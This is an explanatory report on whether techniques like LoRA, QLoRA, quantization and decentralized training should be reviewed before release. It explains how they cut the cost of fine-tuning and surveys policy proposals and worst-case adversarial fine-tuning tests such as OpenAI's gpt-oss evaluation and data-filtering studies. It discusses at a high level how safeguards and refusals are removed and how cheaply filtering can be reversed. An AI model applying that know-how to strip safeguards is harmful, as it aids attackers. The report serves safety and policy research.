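# Should methods and libraries that make AI models cheaper to modify be risk-assessed before release?

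## How models are modified cheaply, and what a review would examine

An enabling method is a technique that makes an AI model cheaper or easier to run or change, without itself being a model. Researchers have published dozens of such methods since about 2020, and programmers have put them into free software libraries, which are collections of reusable code, so that people who could not write the code themselves can use the methods. With these libraries, one person with one graphics card can modify models that a company needed a data center to train. Much of this work is mundane, such as teaching a model a neglected language or the vocabulary of a trade. The same methods also make it cheaper to remove a model's safeguards, meaning the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Safety rules mostly cover models, and almost none cover the methods. Researchers disagree about whether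 they should, and in particular whether someone should assess a method's risks before its inventors publish it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and memory

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in grids called matrices. To run the model, a computer turns text into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another until it produces a prediction of the next word. Training sets the values of the weights, which determine what the model can do and what it refuses to do. If a developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and change it. Other developers keep the file on their own servers and sell only access to the model.

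Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset. The software runs the model on an example and measures how far its output is from the desired one. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error, moves each weight a small step that way, and goes on to the next example. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) say in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that fine-tuning takes orders of magnitude less computing, data and expertise than pretraining, the original training from scratch. They also argue that making fine-tuning even cheaper will increase the hazard.

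Modifying a model can take orders of magnitude less hardware than a data center has and still take a lot. The main constraint is usually memory on the graphics processor (GPU) that does the arithmetic. Fine-tuning generally takes enough memory to hold the whole model several times over, according to *Beyond LoRA* (2026), a study by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models. In the common 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes and its gradient takes two more. Adam, the usual optimizer (the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights), also keeps two running averages for every weight, which take another eight bytes at 32 bits each. The total is twelve bytes per weight, six times what the model itself takes.

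For a model with 65 billion weights, the total is 780 GB. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching figure of more than 780 GB for ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Ten data-center GPUs with 80 GB each would just hold 780 GB. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the same calculation gives 84 GB, which is within the range of roughly 80 to 120 GB in the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

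The count leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the software must keep to compute gradients. These can be large, depending on how much text the model processes at once. In Hugging Face's tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose weights take up about 6 GB at 16 bits, even a memory-saving form of fine-tuning peaked at 22.5 GB.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The standard recipe for eight bits, as Dettmers and colleagues set it out, takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value, scales the group so that this value becomes 127, and rounds everything to whole numbers:

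q = round(127 × w / max|w|)

The software reverses the scaling to use the weight again. Suppose the largest weight in a group, ignoring sign, is −1.27. The scaling factor is then 127 / 1.27 = 100. With four bits and whole numbers from −7 to 7, the factor falls to 7 / 1.27, or about 5.5, and the rounding becomes much coarser.

| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Recovered weight | 4-bit integer | Recovered weight |
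|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.504 | 50 | 0.500 | 3 | 0.544 |
| −1.270 | −127 | −1.270 | −7 | −1.270 |
| 0.034 | 3 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.896 | 90 | 0.900 | 5 | 0.907 |

At eight bits the errors are negligible, but at four bits the smallest weight is rounded to zero. The example also shows how one unusually large weight makes the others less accurate, by stretching the scale they share. The usual remedy is to divide the matrix into small blocks and give each block its own scaling factor. QLoRA uses blocks of 64 weights. Dettmers and colleagues also added a 4-bit format, NormalFloat, whose sixteen levels are closely spaced near zero, where most weights lie. Models in this format had an average perplexity of 27.41, against 34.34 for plain 4-bit integers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

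Storing a 16-bit model in 8 bits halves the memory it takes, and storing it in 4 bits saves three quarters, according to Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for the quantization library bitsandbytes. This makes a model much easier to run, but does not by itself make it possible to train one. A single training step changes a weight by far less than the gap between neighboring 4-bit levels, so rounding would erase most steps.

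### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who worked at Microsoft, found a way to fine-tune a model without touching its stored weights. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

W + BA

The user chooses the rank, r, to be much smaller than d or k. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B, which together form the adapter.

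A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A has as many, so the adapter trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original. Training needs gradients and Adam's running averages only for those numbers. Rank 16 is typical. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) read the settings of 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models and found a median rank of 16.

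Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a small correction is enough because the change a new task requires is simple, even in a complex model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, they report that a correction of rank one or two could suffice for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the frozen weights alone. With rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. The file is useless without the original model, but anyone who has that model can add it in moments.

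Estimates of the memory saving depend on what is counted. Hu and colleagues report a threefold saving, *LoRAFusion* (2025) reports nearly eightfold, and the twelve-byte count above implies about sixfold. The saving in computation is much smaller, since every example still passes through the whole model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to 2025 work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that a well-configured LoRA run matches the performance of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

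### QLoRA

LoRA removes nearly everything from training memory except the frozen weights, and quantization shrinks those weights. QLoRA combines the two. The software stores the original model in the 4-bit format and never changes it. To use a matrix in a calculation, the software expands it to 16 bits, then discards the expanded copy. Gradients flow back through the frozen matrices to the adapters. Training changes only the adapters, which stay at 16 bits, so the method avoids the rounding problem.

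Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, the capacity of one professional graphics card. This is consistent with the size of the model's weights, which take up 32.5 GB at four bits each. The scaling factors, which QLoRA also quantizes, add about 1 GB.

| 65 billion weights | Stored weights | Gradients and optimizer state | Sum, without activations |
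|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit | 130 GB | 650 GB | 780 GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 130 GB | a few GB | somewhat over 130 GB |
| QLoRA | about 34 GB | a few GB | under 40 GB |

The fit is tighter than the last row suggests, because the paper lists the finished 65-billion-parameter model, Guanaco, at 41 GB. A long passage of text could briefly push memory use over the limit, so the method uses "paged optimizers", which move part of the optimizer's data into the computer's ordinary memory and bring it back when it is needed for the next update.

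The middle row shows that most of the fall from 780 GB came from LoRA, which had been public for two years when QLoRA appeared in 2023. QLoRA cut the memory needed from about 130 GB to under 48 GB, or from two data-center cards to one professional card. The reduction mattered more for smaller models, because it brought some of them within reach of consumer hardware. A 33-billion-parameter model takes 66 GB at 16 bits, more than any gaming card of the time could hold, but QLoRA trained one on a 24 GB consumer GPU in under twelve hours. An assessment of marginal risk, the harm something adds beyond what people could already do without it, would start from these comparisons rather than from the headline sixteenfold reduction.

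QLoRA, the cheaper method, performed about as well as 16-bit LoRA on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models from 7 to 65 billion parameters averaged 53.1% after QLoRA and 53.0% after 16-bit LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues made their own comparisons with full fine-tuning on smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They note that full fine-tuning takes more than one server from 11 billion parameters upward, and for their largest models they used 16-bit LoRA as the baseline instead. In 2023, they could therefore only infer that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning at 65 billion parameters, though the inference was reasonable.

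### Offloading and decentralized training

Offloading extends the idea behind paged optimizers. The software keeps the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper than GPU memory, and loads one layer at a time onto the GPU as the calculation reaches it. As Chan and colleagues point out in their 2023 catalogue of cost-cutting research, this reduces the amount of expensive GPU memory needed but leaves the total memory unchanged. The process is slower because the GPU must wait for each layer to arrive.

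Decentralized training spreads one job over many machines in different places, whose owners each contribute a little. The machines must keep exchanging results, and an internet connection is far slower than the cabling inside a data center. Researchers have addressed this by scheduling the work more efficiently and compressing what the machines send. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, training over a network 100 times slower than a data center's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Unlike quantization or LoRA, this approach may raise the total cost of a run, but it lowers the share that each participant pays. It can also mean that no single hardware owner sees the whole job.

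### The libraries and how widely people use them

Few people who fine-tune models write this code themselves. PEFT, a library from Hugging Face, implements LoRA and more than 40 distinct techniques of the same family. Enabling LoRA in PEFT takes two extra commands, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the field. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* page describes how adapters work directly with Transformers, its general library for loading and running models. Bitsandbytes provides the quantization, Unsloth makes training faster and use less memory, and vLLM and SGLang run the finished adapters for many users at once.

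LoRA is the dominant technique for modifying models cheaply. Hugging Face sampled 20,834 model descriptions on its site that mention exactly one such technique, and 98.4% of them mention LoRA. The company suspects this is partly habit, since LoRA came early and has the most tutorials. In the company's own tests, several other techniques beat LoRA on at least one measure. QLoRA is also still in use. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to predicting what proteins do.

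Bitsandbytes had passed 144 million downloads by early December 2026, with 3.6 million in the preceding 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *bitsandbytes* page. These figures include repeated downloads by automated systems, so the number of users is unknown but much smaller. The models people produce are easier to count. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports 13 million users, more than 2 million public models, and over 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Unaffiliated developers, many of whom quantize and adapt other people's models, accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. However, about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

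### Five things a review could examine

A pre-release review assesses possible harm before publication and could change whether or how the work is published. Reviewing QLoRA could mean several different jobs, because the release included a paper, the code behind it, an integration into the Transformers library and 32 fine-tuned models.

The idea in a paper is the smallest thing a review could examine. The idea behind LoRA fits on one line, and a competent programmer can rebuild the method from that line. A reviewer of a paper would have the text and some experiments, and would have to guess what others will do with them.

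Reference code is the code that a method's inventors publish so that others can repeat their experiments. It can include work that is much harder to recreate than the method's formula, such as the low-level GPU programs that make QLoRA's 4-bit arithmetic fast. But reference code can also be rough or missing, so a published idea often needs more work before it becomes a usable tool. Kliukovkin looked for the code of 62 research systems that serve many adapters at once and found none for 34 of them. Of the 14 systems whose instructions he could classify, only four explained how to start a working server.

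A maintained library makes a method easier to use, because its developers keep the method working on new models and hardware and document it for beginners. In PEFT, a user can switch techniques by changing a single setting. Libraries are also updated repeatedly, so a reviewer would have to decide which updates count as new releases. People keep downloading old versions as well. In the three months to early December 2026, about four in ten downloads of bitsandbytes were of versions other than the latest, which had come out in August.

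A hosted fine-tuning service trains models on its own computers for customers. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, does this for open-weight models with LoRA. A review of such a service would examine the company's conduct more than its technology: which jobs it accepts, what it checks in the training data, and which customers it turns away. Chan and colleagues note that the company can install filters, which no outsider can do for a model on someone's own computer. But the company may not be able to monitor a model after the job ends. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that adapters trained on Tinker, then downloaded and merged into the original weights, produced models that behaved like the ones on the service.

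Of the five, only the modified model can answer a dangerous question, so it is the only one a reviewer can test by asking. The number of modified models makes this difficult. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face. People also modify models that have already been modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. Many other modified models never appear on a public site.

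### What a review could decide

The simplest decision is to publish as planned, but a reviewer might instead ask for changes. A paper could leave out a worked recipe for removing refusals, or add an experiment on how its method affects safeguards. A library's maintainers could remove a ready-made script but keep the general function it calls, though this would barely hinder a skilled user.

Delaying release, which means publishing everything at a later date, makes sense only if someone plans to use the extra time. For example, developers of open-weight models could test their safeguards against the new method before everyone else has it.

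Inventors could restrict access by sharing code only with researchers they have vetted, or by offering the method only through a hosted service. This works better for code and services than for ideas, since a reader who has understood W + BA can explain it to anyone. Withholding the method keeps it from everyone outside the group that found it, but only until another group finds it or someone leaks it.

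These decisions also differ in how reversible they are. If a reviewer delays a release, the author can still publish later, but no one can recall a paper, a library version or a set of weights that thousands of people have already copied. A company running a hosted service, by contrast, can tighten its screening or close a customer's account at any time after launch.

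## The case for reviewing methods before release

No one can take back a published method, so advocates of review want it done before publication. The work closest to their position is a 2023 paper by Alan Chan, Ben Bucknall, Herbie Bradley and David Krueger on the hazards of cheap fine-tuning. They treat risk as the product of hazard (how severe and how common the sources of harm are), exposure to those sources, and vulnerability to their effects. They address only hazard, which they argue rises as LoRA, quantization and similar methods cut the cost of fine-tuning, and rises further as decentralized training lets many people share that cost.

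### Cheaper attacks

The argument about lower costs concerns small groups outside government that already want to do serious harm. The paper's example is a chemical weapons attack. Most such groups never attack, because an attack would cost them more than they would gain. If the cost falls a little for all of them, the groups that were closest to attacking go ahead. Chan and colleagues predict only that there will be more attackers overall, not what any particular group will do.

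They set out the steps in an appendix, in words. In symbols, a group attacks when

B > K + pS

where B is what the group expects to gain, K is the cost of preparing the attack, p is the probability that a state identifies the group, and S is the penalty that follows.

Supporters of review assume that cheaper fine-tuning leaves a group's motives unchanged but makes an attack easier, because a fine-tuned model can coach the group through the work. Some groups lack the computing power to fine-tune a model, and cheaper methods remove that obstacle. Others lack the expertise to write training code and prepare training data, and free libraries and tutorials largely provide the code. Even modest coaching could matter, since chemical and biological attacks can fail over small omissions in method, as some attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. Asking a model is also safer for the group than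 looking for a human expert, who might go to the police.

The last step in the argument is that pS barely rises. The defenders Chan and colleagues have in mind are states, which must find the culprit and then impose a penalty. When states try to trace an outbreak or a disinformation campaign, they mostly lack sensors in the right places, and cheap fine-tuning does not supply those. If the problem is processing information, states can already afford to build models for the job. Cheap fine-tuning also does not help a government punish someone in another country's jurisdiction. With B fixed, K lower and pS about the same, an attack becomes worthwhile for more groups.

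How many more attackers cheaper modification enables depends on how much of an attack's total cost is computing. Anyone can rent data-center GPUs by the hour, so for a group that must also buy chemicals and equip a laboratory, the saving from LoRA or QLoRA may be a small part of the total. The argument applies better to fraud or hacking, where the attacker needs little besides a computer.

### Harmful data and the gains to defenders

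One weak point in this argument is the supply of training data. Developers of open-weight models will probably try to remove or suppress knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology before release. A malicious group would then have to remove the safeguards or teach the model what it lacks. Chan and colleagues think removing safeguards is extremely cheap and needs no hard-to-find data, but they are much less sure about adding knowledge. Some of that knowledge is public, including accounts of how Aum Shinrikyo's attacks went wrong, and a language model can explain academic papers to a layperson. But some laboratory skill has never been written down. They also cite Michael Montague's argument that the real bottleneck in biological attacks is testing whether an agent spreads, which seems to be orders of magnitude harder than making it.

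The argument is strong when a model has the knowledge to help but refuses. It is weak when the model lacks that knowledge, because cheaper computing does not supply missing data. The 2023 paper said that models did not yet seem helpful for a chemical attack and that its reasoning applied better to the next generation. Several generations have been released since, so this caveat matters less now.

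The claim that defenders gain little is weaker still. The appendix counts defense only as deterrence, in which a state catches and punishes attackers. But defenders also make attacks fail, for example by fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. An attack that is likely to fail is worth less to the attacker, which lowers B, the term the argument holds fixed. And while states can afford expensive models, many defenders are hospitals, small companies or volunteers who maintain free software, and these benefit most from cheap methods. In the main text, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper fine-tuning could help defenders find software vulnerabilities, so that total damage might fall even if attacks became more frequent, and that the balance between offense and defense remains uncertain. Their premise is strongest for chemical weapons, the case they chose, and weakest for cybersecurity.

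### More models to oversee

The argument about shared harms applies even if no one is malicious. If decentralized training improved greatly, volunteers could pool more computing power than the largest AI companies own and train models of comparable ability. People can also combine models that others have fine-tuned separately. For example, researchers have merged a model trained on a language with one trained on a task to get a model that does the task in that language. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone might one day similarly merge models specialized in code and biology, though they call this highly speculative.

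Most people who build such models would have ordinary reasons, such as wanting a model suited to their own work. But some models would be capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities, and thorough testing can mean hiring specialists in many fields for a long time. It would be hard to make a loose group of contributors pay for this, especially if they are anonymous. An outside organization could run the tests instead, but it might not keep up with the number of models. However, the hazard would not rise if evaluators could reliably test every such model, and their workload depends on how capable a model has to be before it needs a test.

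Chan and colleagues recommend mitigations rather than review before release. They suggest publishing models that resist harmful fine-tuning, making models forget dangerous information, and developing safeguards that survive modification. In an early demonstration of the first approach, Peter Henderson and others tried to make fine-tuning a model for a chosen harmful task as hard as training one from scratch. Chan and colleagues also want more research on when the hazards might materialize. They list substantial benefits of cheaper modification as well. Academics with small budgets can study how models fail, speakers of minority languages can adapt models for themselves, and civil society gets a counterweight to large companies and states. Anyone who uses the paper to argue for review has to argue separately that a method that increases hazards should be examined before release.

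### Proposals to examine research itself

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, describe what such an examination could involve. They focus mainly on realistic fake audio, video, images and text, but say that many of their points apply to machine learning research in general. They say they are not arguing for any specific approach.

One way to distinguish hazards is by who benefits. Software that someone can use directly for harm mostly helps people with little skill or weak motivation. Detailed information, such as code or trained models, helps groups that have some technical ability but no top researchers. Publicity helps people who had not realized that a technique could serve their purposes. A general library such as PEFT does no harm by itself, but it has the same effect as the first kind of hazard, because people who could not have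 written the code can use it.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe how a research result leads to harm. Malicious people have to notice it, make it usable, and get enough out of it to keep using it. Their example of a result stuck partway is Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time. Three years after it appeared, its inventors had not shared the code and no one had built an easy product from it. By contrast, researchers had been able to make fairly good synthetic photographs of faces for more than a year when websites began letting anyone generate one instantly. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an "access ratchet", because wider access generally cannot be undone. On this account, a reviewer should worry more about the library that makes a method easy to use than about the paper that describes it.

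Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend that funders support experts who would assess research proposals at the researchers' request, since the researchers may not know enough about the possible harms. Their model is the committees that approve studies on human subjects, which exempt projects with minimal risk, give slightly riskier ones an expedited review, and examine the rest in full. Some companies already had internal reviews. Google said in 2019 that it considered how people might abuse its research before making it available. Ovadya and Whittlestone think shared procedures might even make research more open, because laboratories were already withholding results on their own judgment.

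They acknowledge difficulties, two of which apply closely to enabling methods. Harmless pieces of research can become dangerous in combination, and QLoRA is itself a combination. Research also advances in small steps, so no single step is clearly the dangerous one, and QLoRA was a small step beyond LoRA.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) raise a different worry, that research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. They call such side effects "capabilities externalities" and ask safety researchers to measure and report how much a method improves both safety and general performance. They supply a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for authors to attach to their papers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential). It includes a question about how the work might hasten dangerous capabilities.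 In a sample sheet for a paper on detecting hidden behavior planted in a model, the answer is that reliable detection could lead armies to trust AI more and use it in weapons.

Another item asks whether the work improves or facilitates research on a long list of general goals, including efficiency, scalability, data compression and optimization. QLoRA would have had to tick that box, though Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the sheet for safety papers, and QLoRA is not one. Researchers fill in the sheet for their own papers, no one checks the answers, and according to the template, no single answer settles whether the work reduces existential risk. The sheet prompts researchers to think before they publish, but it gives nobody the power to delay or change a release. Others would go further and extend to AI the US rules on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate life-science research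 whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm.

### Treaty limits on efficiency research

The most restrictive proposals come from people who fear that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²².

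Limits on computing become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations would match one of today's runs of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), estimates a fall of about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years. Eventually home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research too, though they admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

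Article VIII of the draft restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification of the agreement. It lists four kinds:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems";
- distributed or decentralized training methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and training methods specifically optimized to evade the limits on computing;
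- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to that body for review. They could not permit banned research, and no party could assist it by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities toward superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates the reasoning that limits on large training runs are not enough, because better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a dangerous model.

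Decentralized training is the enabling method that this text covers most clearly. LoRA and QLoRA are doubtful cases, because they save much more memory than computation and people use them to adapt models rather than to develop them from scratch. The agreement also wouldn't cover most fine-tuning done with them. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the data. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on ten million fragments therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/2,500 of the level at which monitoring starts. In their commentary on Article VIII, which is broader than the article itself, Scher and colleagues say that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

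The text of MIRI's earlier draft was broader. It appears as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its research clause, Article VIII, restricts improvements to frontier training methods that would make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". This phrase describes QLoRA almost exactly, but the November 2025 version leaves it out.

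People can share the worry about better algorithms without wanting to restrict research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, defines "algorithmic improvement" to include anything that reduces the computing, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, but it does not restrict such work. Instead, governments would meet at least once a year to review the cap on computing. This approach only works while the cap stays above what ordinary computers can do. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to fail once the cap falls to that level.

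### One method, every published model

Treaty drafters are mostly thinking about future models, but another reason to review enabling methods is that they also affect models that are already public. A reviewer assessing a model before release judges what people could do to it with the methods available at the time. When a better method appears, that assessment goes out of date, along with those of every other open-weight model the method works on.

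When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, a reviewer would have estimated that fine-tuning the largest version took two data-center GPUs. In May, QLoRA made that estimate obsolete by lowering the hardware requirement for LLaMA and other models of similar size, including ones not yet released. No review of LLaMA could have prevented this, and only a review of QLoRA could have covered all those models together.

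Scher and colleagues come close to this argument. They count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Because many of these will be open-weight, they accept that governments cannot stop people from using them. Their proposed agreement would instead limit further training of such models to 10²³ operations. They say an innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning computation would be a major risk to the agreement and could arrive with little warning. Their concern is superintelligence, but the reasoning also applies to someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards.

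There are also far fewer methods than models to review. A small team could examine the 40 or so techniques in the PEFT library before release makes them permanently available, but it could not examine the millions of models on Hugging Face.

But a method that works on many models spreads its benefits as well as its harms, so a reviewer who counts every model that QLoRA makes easier to misuse must also count every model it makes easier to study or adapt to other languages. The harm is also limited to some of these models. QLoRA changes little for small models that people could already fine-tune at home, and making a model cheaper to modify does not make it dangerous if it has no dangerous capabilities. The added risk depends on how many models are capable enough to be dangerous and were previously too expensive to modify.

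Reviewers of models could also allow for future methods by assuming that someone will fine-tune the model cheaply. They could fine-tune it themselves and judge it by the most dangerous version they can produce. A later method that only lowered the cost of fine-tuning would then change their findings little. The case for reviewing methods would rest mainly on the models that developers have already published without such a test.

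## The case for reviewing models and leaving methods alone

If developers publish a model only when the most dangerous version they can make of it is safe enough to give to anyone, nobody has to review LoRA or QLoRA separately. A cheaper method would let more people make that version, but the developer would already have judged it safe enough for anyone to have.

Reviewing models has practical advantages over reviewing methods. A reviewer of QLoRA in 2023 would have had to guess what later models would be like. A model's developer has the finished model, knows what went into its training, and decides whether to release the weights. Developers of large models can also afford serious testing, while inventors of methods often cannot.

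The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends estimating an open-weight model's worst-case capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning, which is intended to make a model harmful. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call tests of modified models necessary for assessing real-world risk. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, calls for testing before an open release to see how well safeguards resist removal. Such tests make reviews of methods unnecessary only if developers run them, the tests are thorough, and any defences developers rely on remain effective.

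### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates do little to show what a determined attacker could do by retraining the model. They worked at OpenAI, and before it released gpt-oss, they tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

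They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To play this attacker, they used OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on puzzles from hacking contests. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there. They published only a general description of the training and did not release the modified weights.

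An attacker with a million dollars doesn't need QLoRA's savings. A test that assumes that budget therefore already covers any method that only makes known modifications cheaper.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared their modified gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

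In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. No model, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which more hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI's researchers also considered marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model did not reach High in either area. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

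People later modified the model, as the testers had assumed they would. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since the release.

### How far to trust the test

Wallace and colleagues say that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not add back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they fine-tuned only their own model and not its competitors, which would tend to exaggerate its marginal risk.

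OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine its methods. The *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) lists 17 recommendations from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI adopted nine of them. METR classed six of the 17 as highly urgent and considered five of those done. The sixth was to state clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were. OpenAI also considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

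OpenAI's scenario has an omission that is directly relevant to enabling methods. METR notes that it left out modifiers with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Other people could start from those weights, so the original test would no longer cover the most capable version available to them.

A bigger problem for this view is that few developers run such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since done this for its Inkling models. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models did.

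Both companies tested models that were behind the frontier, which made a reassuring result more likely. The frontier has moved a long way since 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a level at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The test would be much harder for an open-weight model at that level to pass.

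### Defences built into the model

If the modified version is dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or try to build a model that is harder to make dangerous. The most promising way to do the latter so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model then selected which of them to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents, including many harmless ones. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.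 They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

Running ten thousand steps is cheap at this scale. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. An attacker may not have that data, and some would also lack the skill.

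Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers of such models often publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, especially in larger models, but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability through further training cost well under a dollar for the smallest models and about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. The trend is encouraging for defenders, although $80 is still a small obstacle.

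Filtering can also have no noticeable effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on how it is done. They think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and they are unsure how well it works for subjects like hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

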